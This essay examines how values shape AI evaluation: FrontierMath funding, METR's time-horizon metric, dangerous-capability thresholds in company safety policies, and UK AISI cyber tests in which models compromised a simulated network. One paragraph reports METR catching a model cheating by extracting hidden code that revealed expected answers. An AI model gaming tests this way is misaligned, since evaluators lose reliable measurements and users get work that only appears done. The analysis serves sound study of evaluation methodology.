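The arguments so far treat the choice of tasks as a problem for a benchmark's designers, but designers also need funding. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and used the model's FrontierMath result to advertise it. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. OpenAI had also promised not to train its model on the problems, but only verbally. By January 2025, Epoch AI was facing public criticism for disclosing the funding so late.

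Branford and Kraft think that behaviour of this kind "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That goes too far, because they give no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and a mathematics problem has the same answer whoever pays for it. The funding does show, more narrowly, how a developer's aims can affect a test's design. FrontierMath exists partly because a company wanted to demonstrate mathematical reasoning and paid for a test of it. Another funder might have paid for a test of medical advice in Swahili. The secrecy made things worse, because readers of the o3 announcement couldn't take the funding into account.

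The funding also makes Epoch AI a slightly less independent checker of OpenAI's GPQA Diamond score. But it is unlikely to explain why the two figures agreed, since Epoch AI's measurements also matched the other seven developers' scores.

### Do benchmarks entrench power?

Branford and Kraft see FrontierMath as one symptom of a larger problem. A laboratory with a top score gains publicity, citations and trust, and the cost of competing keeps rising. They argue that the rewards therefore go increasingly to organisations that are already rich, and they describe the effects using four of the political theorist Iris Marion Young's "faces of oppression".

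Young's first face, exploitation, fits cases where many researchers work to raise scores but only large companies can turn the improvements into profitable products. Marginalisation affects researchers who lack computing power or work on languages that popular benchmarks ignore. Branford and Kraft see powerlessness in users who must trust scores they can't check, and in researchers who must compete under rules others wrote. They use Young's term "cultural imperialism" for cases where one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everyone.

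They call the situation an avoidable structural injustice, meaning that it arises mainly from ordinary behaviour and that powerful organisations could change it but haven't. They don't accuse most researchers of bad intentions.

Some of their evidence is strong. Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. A company that optimises its model for such a benchmark has little reason to pay for data about other parts of the world. Branford and Kraft also cite experiments showing that an average score can hide a model's weakness in areas with few questions. They quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for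 different benchmarks.

The claim that benchmarks entrench power is harder to establish. Rich laboratories would have more computing power, staff and publicity even without benchmarks. Public tests can also help newcomers, since a small team with a good score can attract attention without a famous name. Tufa Labs, for example, won the 2026 ARC Prize competition under rules that limited every entrant to a single graphics processor. Branford and Kraft would need to compare the present situation with one in which benchmarks mattered less, but they don't make that comparison. The Llama 4 case also differs in kind from the rest because it concerns dishonest reporting, which everyone in this debate condemns and which would have been just as wrong on a perfectly designed benchmark.

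Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li mostly discuss what designers value. Branford and Kraft add to this by showing how a benchmark can serve a company's interests even if its designers never thought about the company. Declaring the designers' values, as HELM's makers do, wouldn't reveal that the benchmark serves those interests.

Branford and Kraft recommend local tests for particular uses, with more people involved in choosing and auditing them. They concede that science will always need some shared standards. Wider participation would make it less likely that one company chooses the tasks to suit its own interests, but the participants would still have to agree on a single set of tasks. If patients, doctors and insurers each rank three possible medical benchmarks in a different order, Arrow's theorem applies to them as it does to any group of voters.

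## METR's time horizon: measuring AI in hours of human work

Hours of work, unlike benchmark points, mean something outside any particular test. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, therefore proposed measuring AI by the time a skilled person needs to do the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

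The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart of these horizons while AI companies compete for the highest score. Most of these readers look at the same number, though they want to know different things.

### From human timings to a curve

The first version of the test had 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people nine minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run much faster took eight hours. The last seven are research problems in machine learning that take about eight hours each.

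METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks, and its own staff did the shortest ones. Together they made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

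Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked the results as successes or failures. Where a task had a range of possible scores, METR set a pass mark based on human performance. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human and h is the model's 50% horizon. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so p is 50% when t equals h. The number β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

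The fit also needs weights, because some tasks are closely related, such as crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine therefore counts three times as much as a family of one, a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally.

### Reading other success rates off the same curve

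In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects to the headline figure, calling 50% an arbitrary level and a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. But the same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4 at 80%. Their natural logarithms are 0 and 1.39. Suppose a model's log-odds fall by 0.6 every time the task doubles in length. Falling from 1.39 to 0 then takes about 2.3 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of two hours.

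| Success rate | Log-odds | Horizon | Who might care about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 25 hours | A regulator worried about a misuser who can keep trying |
| 50% | 0 | 2 hours | A programmer who can quickly test the result |
| 80% | 1.39 | 24 minutes | A manager who can check only some of the work |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4 minutes | A company that sends the work straight to customers |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but that the two grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days. Marcus's objection therefore matters little for measuring how fast AI is improving on these tasks, but it does matter for choosing a model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly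 five hours*, in The Decoder, gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 has more than twice GPT-5's horizon at 50% but hardly any lead at 80%. If both curves keep their shape, GPT-5 is ahead at 90%, with about nine minutes to Opus 4.5's seven. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates, but the example shows how the required success rate could decide which model ranks higher.

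A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the last group, so the regulator in the table would need results for individual tasks as well as the curve.

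The curve's shape is also open to question. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that pattern, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall between two and 30 minutes, where a small change in ability can change a horizon a lot. But people with different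 aims can settle this kind of question by checking which curve predicts results best, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

### Whose hours, which tasks and what budget?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. If the same ratio held everywhere, a two-hour horizon would equal only 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. The comparison covers just a few repairs, but METR accepts the general point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Who is timed matters a lot to an employer who wants to compare a model with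 experienced staff, but it matters less for the trend, because halving every human time would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged.

The tasks reflect what METR wants to find out. Kwa and colleagues chose them to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, partly because a very capable model might use those skills to do dangerous things on its own. Someone studying whether AI will replace paralegals would have picked other tasks.

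Automatic marking narrows the choice of tasks further, because a program has to be able to recognise success. Kwa and colleagues say this tends to exclude open-ended work and tasks that need sensible value judgements. Their tasks also involve no other people or AI agents, and in few of them does a single mistake have serious consequences. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved as quickly on them as on the others. The rate of improvement varies between sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's tasks. Part of that difference may arise because the people who estimated human times for SWE-bench Verified seem to have underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest repairs.

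METR also limits how long a model can work and how much text it can produce, and then checks whether those limits held it back. The time horizon doesn't include the cost of running the model, which an employer would want to know. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to account for this cost with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for every 1% of extra speed, and that the six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

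Even marking a test can require a decision about what counts. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. A customer who wants working software would count them as failures, while a security official might be more interested that the model could find the hidden code.

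### The latest horizons

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, after METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR had also switched to different software for running the test, but that explained relatively little of the difference. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it called a natural result of updating its tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models on both versions and found that the new one also widens the ratios between models' horizons. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the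 old tasks, it would typically be about 2.3 times as long on the new ones.

The best models soon reached the top of the new scale. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. David Rein of METR, who had earlier led the work on GPQA, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's human completion times are also less certain for the longest tasks, since it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

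In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus gives its 50% horizon as about 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as about four hours. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later update logged on METR's page as of 6 October. METR's next major update, on 20 November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which reported on abilities that could speed up AI research and warned that they were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

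METR warns against several common misreadings of the time horizon. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't mark, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs.

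### Publishing the whole curve

One strong defence of independence is that METR could publish the whole curve behind the time horizon and let readers apply their own requirements. METR already comes close, since it publishes each model's fitted curve, raw results and analysis code. A company that needs 80% reliability and a regulator who worries about a 10% success rate can use the same curve without accepting METR's preference for 50%. The curve amounts to many conditional claims of the form "if you need this success rate, expect it on tasks up to this length", but unlike the conditional results for GPQA Diamond, they all fit on one line of a chart. Costa also recommends reliability curves over a single 50% figure.

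Whatever success rate a reader picks, the horizon still summarises performance on METR's tasks, and tasks can't be ordered on a single scale as success rates can. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour programming jobs and 30% of one-hour negotiations. Its success rate would be 84% on a test with nine programming jobs for every negotiation, and 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. A reader who requires 80% would accept the model on the first test and reject it on the second. Both results would be accurate, but the reader couldn't use them to decide which mixture is the right one.

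METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam compares the four-hour figure for Mythos Preview with data on real work inside AI companies, where models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for faulty tools and unclear requests) and nine minutes at Google. The comparison involves different models, and part of the gap arises because specialists at those companies work faster than METR's contractors, by up to ten times in Naam's estimate. That isn't enough to explain the whole gap. But the companies' figures aren't a neutral standard either, because they depend on which work researchers choose to give to AI, and researchers may hand over harder work as models improve.

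Because METR publishes results for each task as well as a curve, someone who cares about cybersecurity can keep only the security tasks and fit a new curve. However, METR keeps most of the tasks themselves private so that developers don't train models on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely a task resembles their own work. They also can't give more weight to kinds of work that the data leaves out, such as negotiation.

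METR could add such tasks, but it would usually need people to mark them. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the organisation's standard for an employee. These tests cover work that automatic marking leaves out, but they measure success by what METR and Epoch AI need from their staff.

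## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities: how much evidence is enough

METR can publish a curve and let each reader pick a success rate, but a company about to release a model has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. It does if it could help someone make a biological weapon, but tests seldom settle whether it could, so somebody has to say how much evidence is enough. Philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1950s, using drugs and vaccines as examples.

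### Rudner's argument

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) discusses the usual arguments for values in science, many of which pointed out that scientists use values to choose which problems to study. The standard reply, which defenders of the value-free ideal still give, was that this choice is not part of scientific method. Rudner found neither side satisfactory and thought a much stronger case for values was available.

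Rudner's own argument concerns something scientists do as scientists, which is to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but we would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

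Statistical methods still require this judgement. Rudner quotes a textbook author who saw "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5% and 1%, which had become standard without rigid theoretical justification.

### Turning the costs into a cut-off

The argument becomes more exact with numbers. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is dangerous. If a company adds safeguards to a harmless model, it has raised a false alarm, which costs F. The safeguards may, for example, block honest questions from biologists. If it leaves them off a dangerous model, it has missed a danger, which costs M. Assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Adding safeguards then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving them off has an expected cost of pM. The company should add them when

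$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

With F = 1 and M = 99, the cut-off is 1%. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous should get the safeguards, because the expected loss is 0.95 with them and 4.95 without. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%. If the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the 1% cut-off would rise to about 2%.

The formula can also be used to work back from a cut-off to the judgment of harm it implies. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure of the danger is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed danger, even if it has never compared the two. Test data can help to estimate p, but not to decide how many blocked questions are as bad as an epidemic.

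### Should scientists just report the probability?

The formula suggests a division of labour in which scientists supply p and somebody else supplies F and M. Richard Jeffrey proposed this in 1956, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses, because one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be high enough for giving it to animals but too low for giving it to children, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would suit both uses.

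Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. That seems right about a scientist's private beliefs, but people act on published figures. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly on the grounds that private and public decisions differ. An adviser with a vague or complicated opinion still has to choose what to tell a minister, and can hardly ignore the consequences if the statement misleads.

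A more basic difficulty with Jeffrey's proposal is that AI tests produce scores, and there is no agreed way to convert a score on biology questions into a probability that the model would help an attacker.

### Judgements made before the result

Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that value judgements can be left until the evidence is in. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers tried to protect science by separating the discovery of ideas from their justification, which was to rest on reason and evidence alone. But producing evidence involves judgements too. In a 2000 paper, Douglas examined studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancerous makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. Counting them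 as healthy does the reverse, and a regulator who receives only the final percentage can't undo that choice.

People who grade AI models face the same problem. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about hazardous biology, and 45 answers are clearly right, 40 are wrong and 15 are doubtful. It scores 60% if the graders accept the doubtful answers and 45% if they don't. If the company's limit is 50%, the way the graders treat the doubtful answers determines whether the model exceeds it.

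Testers must also decide how hard to try to elicit a model's best performance. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, used to set fixed figures, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger level. According to the change log in the 2026 version, Anthropic replaced these in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. How hard attackers would try is a factual question, so people who disagree about the value of AI could still agree on the answer. The 1% figure was easier to apply, but it's hard to see what would justify it.

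Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by recommending more cautious claims. Scientists who can't support an exact probability can give a range. If they can't support a range, they can say what is possible, or what follows from a stated assumption. With enough hedging, a claim becomes as certain as everyday facts nobody seriously doubts, and practically no risk of error remains to weigh.

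Betz's advice works well for the doubtful answers, because testers can report that the score is between 45% and 60% and explain why. It helps less with elicitation, because a team that spent two weeks looking for a model's best performance can report that but can't say what two months would have revealed. Hedges can also be too vague to use. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one main claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and one supporting claim goes only as far as "somewhat unlikely". Someone applying the cost formula would need to know whether "very unlikely" means 5% or 0.1%.

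### Claude Opus 4: unable to rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic based an important decision on a hedged claim. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic's models had until then used the second level, ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

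Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said the model's knowledge had improved so much that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it. In one trial, people with access to Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those by people with only the internet. Anthropic ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4, and released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 on the same day.

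The decision followed from where the policy put the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If the evidence was unclear, the model got the stronger safeguards. If the policy had instead required proof of danger first, the same evidence would have left Opus 4 at ASL-2.

Much depends on this choice. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The test would flag 80 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones.

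| Test result | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Passed | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

If safeguards are required only when danger is shown, and showing it means a probability above 50%, a flagged model doesn't get them. If they are required unless danger is ruled out, and that means a probability below 1%, even a model that passes gets them. Under either rule, the burden of proof determines the decision, whatever the test result. Better evidence would change this. A model that passed two independent tests of this quality would have a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough for a company to rule the danger out.

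Those who think aims can be confined may see the Opus 4 decision as a success. Anthropic had put its caution into a rule, and a critic who found the rule excessive could still agree that the evidence didn't rule the danger out. "We cannot rule it out" is the kind of claim Betz recommends, since hardly anyone would dispute it. But "rule out" depends on an unstated cut-off, because no test brings the probability to zero. When Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 in Sonnet 4, it must have judged that some remaining chance was small enough, and outsiders can't tell from the phrase how small.

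Anthropic also changed the rule before the tests were over, narrowing the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be correct. In the formula, a less demanding standard makes a false alarm less burdensome, so a company needs less evidence to justify applying it, but the safeguards may also prevent less harm.

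TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its models had come close to several thresholds, but no one could establish whether they had crossed them. The available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, which made the thresholds hard to use as clear red lines. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February and presented the new version as more transparent and accountable. According to TuttoTech, the company also dropped its commitment to stop training automatically if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

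### How three companies define the thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The table describes version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023), so the older wordings may be partly out of date.

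| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training; at a higher level, replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known threats; "Critical": helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or doing the whole job without people | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
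| Cyber threshold | None in its table of thresholds | "High": removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks; "Critical": finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Evidence | A strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Automated tests, followed by closer study by experts | Early-warning tests, followed by a reasoned safety case |
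| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Each biological threshold depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "severe", and people who disagree about how bad an error would be will read these words differently. Anthropic partly clarifies its higher threshold by describing a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The model would have to replace a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

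Anthropic also specifies a baseline for that threshold, which is a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose 5% of attempts at some dangerous task succeed with the AI of 2023, 14% with last year's best model and 15% with a new one. The new model triples the 2023 success rate but adds only one percentage point to last year's. If each model is compared only with the one before it, a series of such increases could raise the danger a great deal without any model crossing a threshold. A regulator concerned about the total danger would therefore prefer the fixed baseline, though a company asking what difference its own release will make could reasonably prefer the recent one.

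Anthropic now asks for less specific evidence than it used to. It wants a strong argument instead of prescribed lists of controls, which it found too rigid for future models. It acknowledges the drawback that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, since the policy relies on flexible arguments and the company can change its contents at any time.

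Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so the company openly weighs aims against each other here. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

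### The December 2026 cyber result

In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model its highest cyber rating for the first time. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that the company classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

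The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published stronger evidence on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI used it to test whether a model could find and use an unplanned route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

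Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that the model's success rate on this network is above about 78%, since a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget, whereas a success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. This is one reason why showing that a model has a capability can be much easier than ruling it out.

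Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team. One standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. But the models also had no internet access or human guidance, which made the attack harder. AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results.

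Disabling the safeguards makes sense in a test of capability, because safeguards can fail and an attacker might steal the model. It would make much less sense in a test of how dangerous the public version is. The setup error had no such justification. AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could break into a more secure network without human help. In April the best model had only managed a small, weakly defended one. The result is also evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra, because that level includes attacking hardened targets when given only a goal, though it is debatable whether a small simulated network without defenders counts as one. Someone who thinks a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm can reasonably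 accept the rating on this evidence, while someone more worried about false alarms could first ask for a test against a live security team.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the network's design. Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, and pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Updating old systems and checking backups is cheap and useful even if the warning is exaggerated, so it requires less evidence than a general claim about what AI can do. Similarly, in Jeffrey's vaccine example, the same probability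 is high enough for one use and too low for another.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most of the thresholds in the table are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm expected from the model. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds when they require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

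A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model could seriously help a novice to build a weapon. If it could, releasing it without safeguards would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The expected increase is therefore one percentage point. Safeguards that stop 95% of misuse would cut this to 0.05 points, or one in 2,000. A company with a risk limit of 0.1 points could then release the model, even though its capabilities had not changed.

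Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in 2024. They found risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately care about harm, but much harder to apply reliably. Someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often the safeguards would fail, as well as what the model can do. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that to set capability thresholds and rely mainly on these for everyday decisions. A capability threshold set this way is a practical substitute for a judgement about harm, so it still depends on aims even if its wording describes only abilities.

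Anthropic and METR recently disagreed about a threshold Anthropic has set for models that dramatically speed up research on AI itself. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in pace, probably because of automated research, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective computing power, a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

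Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing that bases this on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's definition counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. A company that waits to observe a doubling will raise fewer false alarms but may react too late, so including expected doublings favours caution by requiring less proof before the threshold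 is met.

### Should governments set the thresholds?

The cost formula provides one argument against letting companies set their own thresholds. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, all of it in lost sales, and a missed danger costs 99, of which the company would bear only 9 through lawsuits and lost customers. The company's cut-off is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, while society's is 1%. If a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous, the company could leave off safeguards that everyone else would want, even if it had tested the model honestly and calculated correctly.

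Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It thinks the recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all relevant developers and decided which must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. If national governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to agree on common standards of evidence, so that countries don't compete by demanding less. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also thought regulators were ultimately the most appropriate bodies to define risk thresholds.

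The democratic argument for having governments set the limit is that people who never use a chatbot would still suffer in an epidemic, and they have no say in what a company's chief executive considers an acceptable risk. But Alexandrova's objection to leaving value judgements to officials applies here too, because officials who set a limit of 1% would still depend on the testers' decisions about doubtful answers and elicitation.

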